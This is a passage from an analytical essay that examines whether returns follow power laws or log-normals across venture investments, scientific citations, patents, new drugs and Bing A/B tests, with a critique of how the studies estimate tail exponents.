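The tail also contains few investments. Only 1% of the profitable ones, at most 18 investments, returned 22 times the stake or more. Othman doesn't report where the tail starts, how many investments are in it, or a standard error. By the Hill formula, the 95% interval around an estimate of μ = 1.3 excludes 1 only if there are more than 70 tail observations, so there may be too little data to tell whether the mean is finite.

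Many of the returns had not been realized in cash. AngelList generally values a company at the price of its latest funding round, or at cost if there has been no new round. These values also tend to move together. *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?* (Othman, 2026) followed almost 1,500 investments from 2015–2017 and estimated that only about 23% of each month's change in their total value was new, with the rest carried over from earlier months. Othman attributes this to waves of investor optimism and pessimism that affect many start-ups at once. If so, 1,808 investments contain less information than 1,808 independent results would, and the uncertainty about μ is larger than the formula gives.

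### Longer holding periods and an infinite mean

Six months before publishing the estimate of 1.3, Othman reported a more extreme result for seed investments, which are among the first that outsiders make in a start-up. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019), he concluded that an investor who misses the best seed deal will eventually do worse than someone who invests in every credible deal. He explained in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that this is because winning seed investments follow a power law with an infinite mean. That tail appears only once start-ups are a little over five years old.

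Holding investments longer makes the tail of returns heavier, because winners keep growing until their owners sell, after waits of random length. In Reaction Wheel's model, with 20% growth a year, μ falls to 1 when the average wait is five years, and falls further when the average wait is longer. Seed investors hold their shares longest and through the years of fastest growth, so their returns should have a heavier tail than those of later investors.

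But growth slows as a start-up ages. Othman estimates that a start-up grows about as much in its third and fourth years together, or in its fourth, fifth and sixth, as in its first year alone. This roughly fits a growth rate inversely proportional to the company's age. If the slowdown continued this way, a company's value would rise as a power of its age instead of exponentially. Exponentially distributed waits would then produce a heavy tail with a finite mean.

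Whether the mean is infinite therefore depends on how start-ups behave at ages for which AngelList had little data. In 2019 the platform had records of only about seven years of deals, so few of its investments could have been more than five years old. Koh and Othman acknowledge in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (2020) that the infinite mean came from a theoretical model fitted to the data rather than from a direct empirical study.

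Koh and Othman looked for direct evidence in the portfolios of 10,665 AngelList investors. For each additional company in a portfolio, the mean annual return was 0.069 percentage points higher and the median 0.090 points higher. Any skewed distribution could explain the rise in the median. They treat the rise in the mean as evidence for an infinite-mean power law, because with a finite mean the expected return of a random portfolio does not depend on its size.

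Their argument would work for total returns, but they averaged annual rates, which diversification raises under any distribution. Suppose one start-up becomes worthless and another returns four times the stake after four years, which is 41% a year. If two investors each put the same amount into a different one, their annual returns average −29%. An investor who splits the same total equally between the two start-ups doubles it in four years, a return of 19% a year. The total gain is the same in both cases.

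Koh and Othman note that better investors may make more investments, which could also explain the result. Both worked for AngelList, and their paper presents the company's Access Fund, which spreads money over many start-ups, as a way to benefit from the pattern. That connection is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### Why an infinite mean does not justify any price

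Othman points out that if the mean return were infinite, any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price. This conclusion requires the fitted formula to hold for returns of every size, but real returns have an upper limit, and their average depends on that limit.

Suppose that two thirds of seed investments lose everything and that returns on the rest follow a power law with μ = 0.9, starting at one times the stake. If no investment can return more than 5,000 times the stake, roughly what Uber's earliest investors made, the average return is 4 times the stake. An investor who paid five times as much for the same shares would lose money on average, because every return would be a fifth as large. If the limit were ten million times the stake, the average would still be 12 times the stake. To reach that limit, a start-up that sold shares at a valuation of $10 million would have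 to become worth $100 trillion, more than the net wealth that all listed US firms created for their shareholders in a century.

The formula also applies only to deals like those in the data. *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) argues that an investor who keeps buying will eventually reach weaker start-ups, whose prospects fall faster than their prices. Below some level of quality, winners no longer come from an infinite-mean distribution, and the case for buying more start-ups disappears. Othman's advice therefore applies only to "credible" deals. In the interview with Kauffman Fellows, he admitted that the 2019 report in effect defined these as AngelList's past winners, which doesn't help an investor choosing in advance.

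### Failures missing from the data

Private companies have no daily share price, so outsiders learn what one is worth when it raises money, goes public or finds a buyer. All of these are more likely after its value has risen, so the average of the observed returns is too high.

*The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2004) illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every observed return is then the same, whatever happened to the companies that have not gone public, so the returns show only the threshold for going public. The distribution can still be estimated from when companies go public. If 10% do so within a year, then the best tenth of first-year results must start at a tenfold gain. The fractions that go public in later years give further points on the distribution.

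Cochrane's correction applies this idea to a more realistic model. The logarithm of each company's value changes every quarter by a normally distributed amount. A rise in value makes a new funding round, listing or sale more likely, and a fall makes closure more likely. Cochrane chose the parameters under which the model was most likely to produce the observed returns, closures and number of companies still private at each age.

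Correcting for selection reduced the mean return from 698% to 59%, but part of the drop arises because the first figure is the total return up to a listing or acquisition and the second is an annual rate. The corrected logarithmic return averaged 15% a year with a standard deviation of 89%. In this model the median company gains about 16% a year, and the mean is much higher because a few companies gain enormously. The main evidence for such high volatility is that companies went public, were acquired or failed slowly and steadily as they aged. If typical growth had been strongly positive, nearly all of them would soon have gone public or been acquired, and if it had been strongly negative, nearly all would soon have failed. Cochrane got similar results when he treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless.

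He also found that a log-normal described the observed returns well. His model assumes log-normal growth, so it doesn't test the log-normal against the power law, but his result differs less from Othman's than it seems to. Compounding the corrected volatility of 89% a year for five years gives a log-normal with σ of about 2, which an investor with a few hundred deals could hardly tell from a Pareto with μ = 1.3.

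Othman's sample of 1,808 investments also has a selection problem. It leaves out investments whose value had not changed, and some of those companies had probably stalled, so the average return is too high. The omission should affect the estimate of μ much less, because a company whose value has multiplied many times will usually have raised money at the new price and so be in the sample.

Kisseleva, Mjøs and Robinson (2025), in *Evaluating Selection Bias in Early-Stage Investment Returns*, measured the bias directly with Norwegian tax records, which cover share purchases in essentially all new firms. They identified promising firms by traits visible at registration, such as an English-language name or a location near a large university city. These firms were 14% of all new firms and received 88% of the venture capital. The average promising firm returned 1.6 times the money invested, but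 the median firm barely returned the investment. Under pessimistic assumptions about firms with missing data, investors lost 30% on average. Venture-backed firms returned an average of 2.6 times the investment when valued at funding-round prices, and 2.0 times after allowing for failures.

The firm at the 99th percentile returned three to nine times as much as the firm at the 90th, depending on the method. In a pure power law, a ratio of three corresponds to μ = 2.1 and a ratio of nine to μ = 1.05. A log-normal gives the same two ratios when σ is about 1 and about 2. Even with nearly complete records of a country's new firms, the way missing values are handled can change the estimated power law from one with a finite variance to one with a barely finite mean.

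### Concentration among deals and investors

The share of returns that comes from the best investments is easier to interpret than an exponent. William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that about 8% of the investments in one venture fund's full portfolio produced about 55% of its gross returns (2014 study, cited in Jackson and Strebulaev, *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, 2026). Koh and Othman cite a similar figure for more than 7,000 investments by the fund-of-funds Horsley Bridge between 1985 and 2014. Six percent of those deals returned at least ten times the amount invested and produced 60% of total returns.

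The top-share formula gives μ of about 1.3 and 1.2 for these figures, close to Othman's estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't evidence for a power law over a log-normal, because log-normals with σ of 1.5 and 1.8 would give the same shares.

The investment adviser Cambridge Associates reports in *How Concentrated Is Value Creation in Venture Capital?* that deals outside each year's top ten produced most of the gains on average. This contradicts a popular version of the power-law idea, that only ten deals a year matter, but it is compatible with a heavy tail. If returns followed a Pareto distribution with μ = 1.3 and investors made 3,000 equal investments in a year, the best ten would produce about 27% of the total.

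Profits are even more concentrated among investors than among deals. Jackson and Strebulaev estimated lifetime profits for about 12,000 US venture capitalists from their companies' funding rounds. For each investment, they took the value of the stake when the company went public or was acquired, adjusted it for dilution in later rounds, and subtracted the amount invested. For companies that were still private, they reduced the latest valuation by 32%, because earlier research had found that start-ups valued above $1 billion were overvalued by 48% on average. Net profits totaled about $1.2 trillion in 2024 dollars. The top 1% of investors, about 120 people, made 57% of that, and the top 5% made 90%.

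These figures, like those for shareholder wealth, are shares of a net total, so other investors' losses make the concentration look greater than it is. Only 20% to 40% of the investors made a lifetime profit, depending on the return Jackson and Strebulaev assumed the money could have earned elsewhere. Lifetime profit also depends on how many deals an investor made and how much money each involved, so we can't infer from the 57% how heavy-tailed the outcomes of single choices are.

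### Buying everything or picking a few

To test Thiel's advice, Othman drew 50,000 random portfolios of ten deals each from the 1,808 deals in his data and compared them with an index that put the same amount into every deal. The index beat 66% of the portfolios before fees and 74% after fees. When he replaced the profitable returns with random draws from the fitted power law, the figures were 73% and 78%.

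This result shows that most small portfolios miss the big winners. Before fees, the index and the average random portfolio have the same expected return, because every deal is equally likely to be chosen. A portfolio of ten deals has about a 10% chance of including one of the best 1%, and the few portfolios that include one raise the average. The best random portfolio typically returned about 19 times the money invested, although no skill went into choosing it.

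An investor who can pick somewhat better than chance would therefore have a higher expected return than the index before fees, but could still do worse than the index most of the time. The better choice depends partly on how much risk the investor can bear. A large pension fund that invests through many skilled pickers gets most of the higher expected return along with most of the index's reduction in risk. Someone who can afford only ten small investments and has no special skill should prefer the index, if its fees are reasonable.

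In 2019, Othman made a stronger case for indexing, telling Kauffman Fellows that it beats 90–95% of investors over ten years, even if those investors have some skill in selection. But the published report did not include the simulations behind this figure. If the simulations used the infinite-mean model, the figure is only as reliable as that model.

A true index of start-ups is also hard to buy, since founders decide whose money to accept and the most promising companies can turn most investors away. It would have to cover many years as well as many companies. Othman constructed a hypothetical portfolio of every seed deal on AngelList from 2015 to 2017, and it did not include Anthropic or similar companies that now account for much of the platform's remaining value.

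### How much of the tail investors can foresee

Investors can at least rule out most firms in advance. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, report that fewer than 0.5% of US firms receive venture capital, but 47% of the firms in their sample of stock-market listings from 1995 to 2018 had received it. The investors' money and advice may explain some of this success. Still, most new firms are small local businesses that no one expects to become large, and in Norway a few facts available at registration identified most of the candidates for growth.

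Picking the winners among the candidates is much harder. Othman sorted the first funding rounds of more than 6,000 start-ups from 2015–2021 into ten groups by valuation. In the most expensive group, 54.9% of the start-ups later raised money at a higher share price, compared with 48.5% of the others. But the chance of returning at least ten times the investment had no clear relation to valuation. Ranked by that chance, the most expensive group came fifth and the cheapest sixth.

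Investors may still have had some idea which companies would become most valuable. A start-up valued at $20 million must become four times as valuable as one valued at $5 million to give the same return. If both are equally likely to return ten times the stake, the higher price was roughly justified. Prices take account of much of what investors foresee, so returns mostly reflect what they did not foresee. An agent choosing among actions that have no market price, such as most research projects, may be able to foresee larger differences in return.

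Past success offers another test of foresight, because if results were pure luck, investors who did well once would do no better than others the next time. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) cites a 2005 finding by Kaplan and Schoar that the returns of a firm's successive private equity funds had a correlation of nearly 0.5. The paper itself finds that each additional stock-market listing among a venture firm's first ten investments predicts up to an 8% higher rate of listings among its later ones, although the effect fades with time. For individual investors, Jackson and Strebulaev found that having at least five earlier successes makes a deal 6.7 percentage points more likely to succeed, which is nearly half the average success rate of about 14%.

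A venture firm's success can persist without skill at picking companies. In a study by Nanda and colleagues, early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms that had done this once could not reliably do it again. But early success got them into later funding rounds and larger investor groups. Nanda and colleagues concluded that an initial win, which may be partly luck, improves a firm's access to good deals, which then keep it ahead.

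Jackson and Strebulaev used the Midas List, the *Forbes* ranking of the top 100 venture investors, to try to separate access from skill. An investor ranked 98th is probably no more skilled than one who would have ranked 103rd, but only the one on the list gets the publicity. *Forbes* doesn't publish the ranks below 100, so Jackson and Strebulaev reconstructed the ranking from each investor's deals. They then compared investors who narrowly made the list with those who seemed to have narrowly missed it, over the three years before and after publication.

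When the five investors on each side of the cut-off were compared, making the list raised the yearly chance of investing in a company later worth at least $5 billion by 14.3 percentage points. With ten on each side, the increase was 9.4 points. In neither case was there a statistically significant effect on the overall measure of success, which also counts stock-market listings, valuations of at least $1 billion and sales of companies for at least five times the capital they raised. In a separate comparison, investors who unexpectedly made the list were matched with investors who unexpectedly did not, and making the list raised the chance of at least one successful investment in a year by 5.5 points.

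Appearing on a magazine's list is unlikely to make an investor a better judge of start-ups. The investors' fame could help their companies succeed, for example by attracting customers and other investors, but companies they already owned did no better after the listing. Jackson and Strebulaev therefore think better access is the more likely explanation.

The reconstructed ranking is rough, which weakens the test. Its top 100 included only 31% of the investors whom *Forbes* ranked 91st to 100th, so some of the supposed near misses may not have been close. *Forbes* also collects information from investors, so an inclusion that looks surprising may reflect promising deals that the researchers could not see.

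If access explains much of the persistence, some of the tail must be foreseeable, because access to a start-up is valuable only if someone can tell in advance that it is better than average. Successful investors' advantage then lies partly in being allowed to invest in start-ups that other investors also want. Jackson and Strebulaev found that investor backgrounds that predict successful deals, such as having founded a successful start-up, did not predict higher fund returns after fees. Successful investors may keep the gains by charging higher fees, or the data on fund returns may be too limited to show a difference.

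## Scientific papers, patents and new drugs

Researchers seldom have a market price to guide their choice of project. A project often results in a paper, a patent or a new drug, and each can be counted as a single action, although it usually takes a team several years of smaller decisions. Papers have the most data, because databases record their citations. A citation shows that another author found the paper worth mentioning, but this is only loosely related to how much the paper added to knowledge. There is less data on patents and drugs, but some of it is measured in money.

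### Power law or log-normal

*Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) credits the historian of science Derek de Solla Price with first suggesting that citations to the most-cited papers follow a power law. *How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) tested this on 783,339 papers published in 1981, counting citations up to June 1997. About 47% of the papers had none, and 64 had more than a thousand. A straight line through the top 12,000 papers, ranked by citations on logarithmic axes, gave a μ of about 2, and lines through the distribution itself gave 1.6 to 1.8. Such log-log fits are weak evidence, but Clauset and colleagues later got 2.16 from the same papers by maximum likelihood.

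Ten years later, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) offered a rival account in *Universality of citation distributions*. A paper in developmental biology was about 50 times more likely to reach 100 citations than one in aerospace engineering. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. On this scale, an aerospace paper with 20 citations ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100. After the rescaling, the curves for all the fields they examined nearly coincided, and a single log-normal with σ of about 1.14 fitted them. With that σ, the top 1% of papers would receive 12% of all citations and the top 10% would receive 44%.

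Later tests supported neither side fully. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) found that many fields have similar distributions, but with too many exceptions to call the shape universal. Brzezinski applied the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to 2.2 million articles in 27 fields and rejected the power law in 13 of them. In the other 14, μ ranged from 2.2 to 3.7, and the power law usually covered less than 1% of the articles. Other distributions generally fitted about as well. *Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) compared the log-normal with a "hooked" power law, which adds a constant to each count so that the curve bends at the low end. Both fitted better than a pure power law, and about equally well.

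Much of the disagreement about μ probably comes from counting citations to papers of different ages. Brzezinski used a five-year window, while Redner's papers had been in print for about sixteen years. Golosovsky (2017), in *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free*, followed 40,195 physics papers published in 1984 for 25 years. In the first years, a log-normal and a power law with μ between 3 and 4 fitted equally well. After that, the power law fitted better and μ kept falling, because ordinary papers stopped collecting citations after 10 to 15 years while the most-cited papers kept collecting them. The top 1% of papers received 44% of the citations made in the 25th year.

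The same ageing limits the rescaling result. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, found that the rescaled curves for physics, mathematics and economics coincide six years after publication but later separate. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) also finds that the tail for 1984 papers grows heavier and eventually stabilises, whereas Golosovsky saw no sign of stabilisation within 25 years. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, conclude that neither a log-normal nor a power law describes citations universally. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) offers one reason. In its model, total citations are close to log-normal if bursts of citations are isolated and closer to a power law if large bursts cluster.

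### Concentration in recent data

Recent studies report shares that don't depend on any fitted curve. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) covers papers that used data from an archive of space-telescope observations. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (Sankaralingam, 2025) reports citations to the 55 papers from ISCA 2017, a computer-architecture conference. *StatCite* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 189,101 papers in statistics and data science and counts only citations among them. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) examines 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference, where the median paper had 2 citations and the average was 6.5. The last column of the table gives the σ of a log-normal distribution with the same share.

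| Papers | Share of citations | Equivalent σ |
|---|---|---|
| Space-telescope data (*The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*) | Top 10% have about 50% | 1.3 |
| ISCA 2017 (Sankaralingam) | Top 18% have about 75% | 1.6 |
| Statistics and data science (Deng and colleagues) | Top 20% have about 80% | 1.7 |
| Brazilian AI conference (*Eleven Years of BRACIS*) | Top 1% have 27% | 1.7 |

All four are wider than the log-normal of Radicchi and colleagues, partly because some of the collections mix papers of different ages, and older papers have had longer to gather citations. The last figure also depends on only about ten papers.

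The recent evidence on exponents is weaker. Deng and colleagues infer a heavy tail from a log-log plot that looks roughly straight. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted lines to the logarithms of citations and rank for 106,622 AI papers, with an R² of about 0.8. They print exponents of roughly 900 to 1,400, which must be a mistake of scale. The exponent for rank is the reciprocal of μ, so if the intended values were 0.9 to 1.4, μ would be between 0.7 and 1.1. That would imply an infinite mean in some subfields, but a line fitted this way is too unreliable to support that conclusion.

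### How citations attract citations

Price also proposed that the tail results from a process he called cumulative advantage, which network researchers call preferential attachment. A paper with many citations is easier to find, so more authors read and cite it, which makes it even easier to find.

A simple version of the model works as follows. One new paper appears at a time and cites m earlier ones. It picks each earlier paper with a probability proportional to k + a, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and a is a positive constant that gives uncited papers a chance. After t papers, all the weights k + a add up to about (m + a)t. A paper with k citations therefore gains new ones at the average rate

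m(k + a) / ((m + a)t).

Solving this equation for a paper that appeared at time s gives k + a = a(t/s)^(m/(m + a)), so the oldest papers have the most citations. The fraction of papers with more than x citations is then

Pr(k > x) = (a / (x + a))^(1 + a/m).

For large x this is a power law with μ = 1 + a/m. If a equals m, μ is 2, about what Redner found.

In this model all papers are equally good, and the heavy tail comes from differences in age, much as it came from differences in waiting time in Reaction Wheel's model of start-ups. Citation counts for papers published at the same time differ by chance, but they follow a negative binomial distribution, which is light-tailed. The 1984 physics papers were all the same age, yet their citation counts were heavy-tailed. So either some papers were much more appealing from the start, or existing citations attract new ones more strongly than the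 model assumes.

Golosovsky's model includes both. Authors can find a paper directly, through a database or a colleague, or indirectly, in the reference list of another paper they are already citing. The number of direct citations depends on the paper's "fitness", or appeal to readers, which stays fixed after publication and follows a log-normal distribution with σ of about 1.1. Each direct citation can set off a chain of indirect ones. The initial chance that an author copies the reference rises from 0.25 for a paper with one citation to about 0.66 for a paper with a hundred. For most papers the chain dies out. Above roughly 760 citations in physics, 113 in economics and 55 in mathematics, each citation leads on average to at least one more, and the paper can keep gaining citations indefinitely. When Golosovsky kept the chance of copying constant, the model still fitted ordinary papers but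 failed for the most-cited ones.

If citations followed fitness alone, the top 1% of papers would receive about 11% of citations, but in the 25th year the top 1% received 44%. In the model, attention after publication accounts for most of the difference. But a method that proves useful to each new generation of physicists would also attract citations for decades. Because the model fixes a paper's appeal at the start, it would count many of those citations as copying.

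Other studies find the same feedback. In Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, the rate of new citations is consistent with growth in proportion to existing ones. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* (2026) estimates this effect together with others, such as shared topic and self-citation, and finds that an increase of one standard deviation in a paper's existing citations goes with a 43% higher rate of new ones. This doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of merit, since good papers would have more citations both past and future. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) finds that citations are more unequal among preprints (papers posted online before journal review) than among journal articles, and concludes that preferential attachment is too weak to explain this by itself.

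Experiments could separate the effect of attention from that of merit, and language models make some of these experiments easier to run. In *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025), simulated authors chose references from a list of recommended papers. Replacing the recommendations with random ones weakened the power-law pattern more than hiding the citation counts did, so which papers the simulated authors saw mattered more than their preference for famous ones. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had eight language models choose references over eleven rounds. The share of citations going to the top 1% rose from about 4% to between 5% and 6%.

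Counting more citations doesn't remove this kind of error. If a thousand authors each judged a paper independently, their mistakes would largely cancel out. But *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) points out that authors who follow one another's citations repeat the same mistakes, so even a very large dataset can preserve the bias. Early luck can therefore have an effect on a paper's measured outcome that grows for decades.

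### The value of patents

Patents, like papers, cite earlier work, and researchers can compare patent citations with estimates of patents' value in money. The money values have a heavier tail than the citations, although preferential attachment suggests that citations may have a heavier tail than the value they are supposed to measure. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) estimated μ at about 3 to 5 for patent citations, but at only 0.6 to 1 for money values, which came from owners' estimates in the Netherlands and Britain and from Harvard University's licence revenues.

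Patents that attract more citations tend to be worth more. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, obtained owners' estimates of the value of 964 inventions whose German patents had been renewed for the full term, and the more valuable ones were later cited more often. But citations probably rise much more slowly than value. If citations rose as a fixed power of value, with μ of 4 for citations and 0.8 for value, a patent worth ten times as much would attract only about 60% more citations. An agent that selected patents by citations would often find valuable ones but greatly underestimate how much more the best are worth.

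Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the value tail. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel found that a log-normal distribution fitted the German survey better than a Pareto distribution. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that a log-normal roughly describes the whole distribution, but argue that the far tail is heavier. Their lowest estimates of μ imply an infinite mean. Those estimates come from small samples or from surveys in which owners chose among broad ranges of value, so although they are good evidence of a very heavy tail, they don't reliably show whether μ is above or below 1.

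Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from firms and universities. The top tenth of each set accounted for between 48% and 93% of its total returns. A log-normal distribution would give these shares with σ between about 1.2 and 2.8. Returns at the upper end of this range are far more concentrated than citations usually are. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments should not judge a technology programme by its number of failures, and that the returns on even a large portfolio of projects depend a lot on chance.

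Owners' estimates in such surveys draw on hindsight. Stock market reactions come closer to measuring the value expected when a patent is granted. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) measured how US firms' share prices moved in the days after the patent office granted them a patent. It estimated what part of each movement was due to the patent and multiplied that part by the firm's market value. The median patent was worth about $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the average about $10.3 million. A log-normal distribution with that ratio of average to median would have a σ of about 1.5, and the top tenth of patents would hold about 60% of the total value.

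This tail is less informative than it looks, because part of it comes from the tail in firm size. Kogan and colleagues assume that a patent's effect on the firm's percentage return follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, which is light-tailed, and then multiply by the firm's market value. They also assign equal values to patents granted to the same firm on the same day, which hides differences between them.

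All these figures measure private value, which is what a patent is worth to its owner. An invention that competitors can copy freely may be worth little to its owner and a lot to everyone else. Nobody has a comparable measure in money for most scientific papers, so we don't know whether their value is more or less heavy-tailed than their citation counts.

### Revenue from new drugs

Drug companies spend heavily on each new compound, and sales are a fairly clear measure of the result for the company. *Returns on Research and Development for 1990s New Drug Introductions* (Grabowski, Vernon and DiMasi, 2002) estimated lifetime revenues, net of production and marketing costs, for 118 drugs launched in the US between 1990 and 1994. The top tenth accounted for 52% of the total, and only about a third of the drugs earned more than the average development cost.

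The study reports results by tenths and does not fit a distribution. A log-normal with σ of 1.3 would give the top tenth 52%, and so would a Pareto with μ of 1.4. With only about a dozen drugs in the top tenth, one could hardly determine from the data which fits better. Drugs are near the low end of the range that Scherer and Harhoff found. One likely reason is that the number of patients limits sales. Another is that cheap copies arrive when the patent expires, so a successful drug's sales can't keep growing for decades as a successful firm's can.

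The share also covers only drugs that reached the market. *Clinical Development Success Rates for Investigational Drugs* (Hay et al., 2014) found that about one in ten drugs entering clinical trials are eventually approved. Together, the two results imply that about 1% of the compounds that enter trials produce half the revenue. A company deciding which compounds to test therefore faces a much more concentrated distribution of revenue than the one for approved drugs.

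Some of the differences among drugs can be seen before launch, although by the year before launch the company has already paid for the trials. *Pharmaceutical Forecasting: Throwing Darts?* (Cha, Rifai and Sarraf, 2013) compared analysts' forecasts of peak sales with the actual figures. Most forecasts made a year before launch were wrong by more than 40%. Errors of that size matter more for budgeting than for choosing between drugs. In a log-normal distribution with σ of 1.3, a drug at the 90th percentile earns more than five times as much as the median drug, so analysts could still tell the two apart with a forecast that is 40% too low.

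### Foreseeing the best papers

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two separate review committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%. Random acceptance would have made this about 77%, so the committees agreed only a little more than chance. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed the papers for seven years and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted ones.

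Sankaralingam cites this result as evidence that reviewers' judgements of significance don't predict impact. But Cortes and Lawrence did find a correlation among the rejected papers, and concluded that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising excellent ones. The accepted papers had also all passed the same cut-off, so their scores covered a smaller range, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

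Grant reviewers seem to do somewhat better. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after they adjusted for the applicants' earlier records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and replied that scores predicted little among the best-rated fifth of applications, where most funding decisions are close.

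A paper's first few years of citations help predict its later count. *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes a model that used five years of citations to predict the range in which a paper's count would fall after 25 years. Its predictions were correct for 93.5% of the papers published in the *Physical Review* journals in 1960. The model combines fitness, preferential attachment and the decline of interest with age. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) tried to replicate its performance and got enormous errors for some papers. On average, its predictions were worse than using the early citation count alone. A high success rate is also less impressive when most papers get few citations, because predicting a low range is then usually right.

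It is harder to predict which papers will be cited most. The study of space-telescope papers found that the citation rate in roughly the first ten years is a poor guide to which papers will end up with the most citations. Many of the top papers' citation rates were still rising. An agent that judges research after five years can therefore rule out most projects that will have little influence, but can't reliably rank those that may have a lot.

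Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, found that a scientist's most cited paper, counting citations over ten years, was equally likely to be their first, their last or any other. Scientists make great discoveries more often early or in mid-career mainly because they publish more papers then. Randomly reordering each scientist's papers gave nearly the same pattern, so there was no sign that scientists got better at producing hits with experience.

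Despite this randomness, some scientists have better prospects than others. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as the product of two log-normal factors: luck, which is drawn separately for each paper, and Q, which stays constant throughout a scientist's career. In the physics data, luck had about four times the variance of Q on a logarithmic scale, so differences between scientists would account for about a fifth of the variation. Q may reflect more than ability, because a well-known author or a prestigious laboratory also attracts citations. The physicists in the sample had all published for at least twenty years, so the estimate leaves out those who stopped sooner.

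*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that a scientist's best paper falls at a random point in their career, but found that the second- and third-best tend to be close to it in time. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak of this kind, lasting 3.7 years on average. The start of a streak is hard to predict, but once a scientist has produced a hit, the next few papers are more promising than usual. A 2021 follow-up found that streaks often begin when a scientist who has been exploring several topics settles on one of them.

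Sajindra and Ó Colgáin tested a simpler track record on researchers in Ireland. Those who had written more than one paper in the most-cited tenth of its field in a single year tended to write more such papers in later years. A paper could qualify in any field its journal belonged to, and about a quarter of all papers did, so the filter was fairly generous. Yet the median winner of peer-reviewed national or European funding either had no such paper or scored lower than the median researcher in the study's ranking. The reviewers may have overlooked influential researchers, or they may have valued work that attracts fewer citations. A ranking based on citations can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Famous researchers may also keep attracting citations partly because they are famous.

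## Product changes tested in online experiments

A company that runs a website can measure the effect of a single action more cleanly than a scientist or an investor can. In an A/B test, it shows a change to randomly chosen users, keeps the old version for others, and compares the two groups' average results. Random assignment keeps early luck from distorting the comparison the way it distorts citation counts. Companies also run thousands of such tests. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 a year, as Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026).

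### The tail of true effects at Bing

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 tests of changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The average test lasted about eleven days and had 19 million users. The main outcome was the success rate, the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for, judged from their behaviour. People who work on Bing value a 1% improvement in this rate at hundreds of millions of dollars. The sample covers parts of Bing where engineers saw little difference between ideas beforehand, so the differences in effect were mostly unforeseen.

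Most changes had almost no measurable effect. The middle half of the results spanned 0.036%, close to the 0.039% expected from noise alone given the average standard error of 0.029%. But the largest measured gain was 1.525%, more than fifteen times the largest standard error.

Azevedo and colleagues modelled each result as a true effect plus sampling noise, so that they could separate the two. With millions of users per test, the noise is close to normal and its standard error is known. They assumed that the true effects follow a Student t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a power-law tail on each side, and chose the centre, width and tail exponent that made the measured effects most probable. The estimated tail exponent μ was 1.15 for the success rate and between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-run measures. Normal noise has a light tail, so in this model the extreme results must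 come from the changes themselves. A follow-up article, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses a μ of 1.31 for Bing.

The evidence for a heavy tail is stronger than the evidence for the exact exponent. In a t-distribution, the shape of the middle constrains the shape of the tail, so the estimated exponent depends partly on the many ordinary results as well as the few dozen in the tail. Alex Deng had earlier used a different model, in which some changes have no effect and the effects of the rest follow a normal distribution. That model also produces many tiny effects and a few much larger ones, but its tail is light.

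The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to a 2019 version of the Bing paper that marketingbs quotes in *The inequality of A/B testing*. In a sample of 1,466 tests, 2% is about 29 ideas.

Engineers at Bing care more about long-run measures of how much people use the search engine, but the tails for those measures are much less certain. The estimates of μ for the two measures were 4.0 and 3.8, which would mean far thinner tails. But the results varied about as much as they would from noise alone, so they contain little information about the true effects. A heavy tail in the success rate therefore doesn't show that the changes' long-run value is also heavy-tailed.

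### Many small tests or a few large ones

Even Bing has too few users to measure every idea precisely. The more ideas it tests, the fewer users each test gets, and the larger an improvement must be for the test to detect it.

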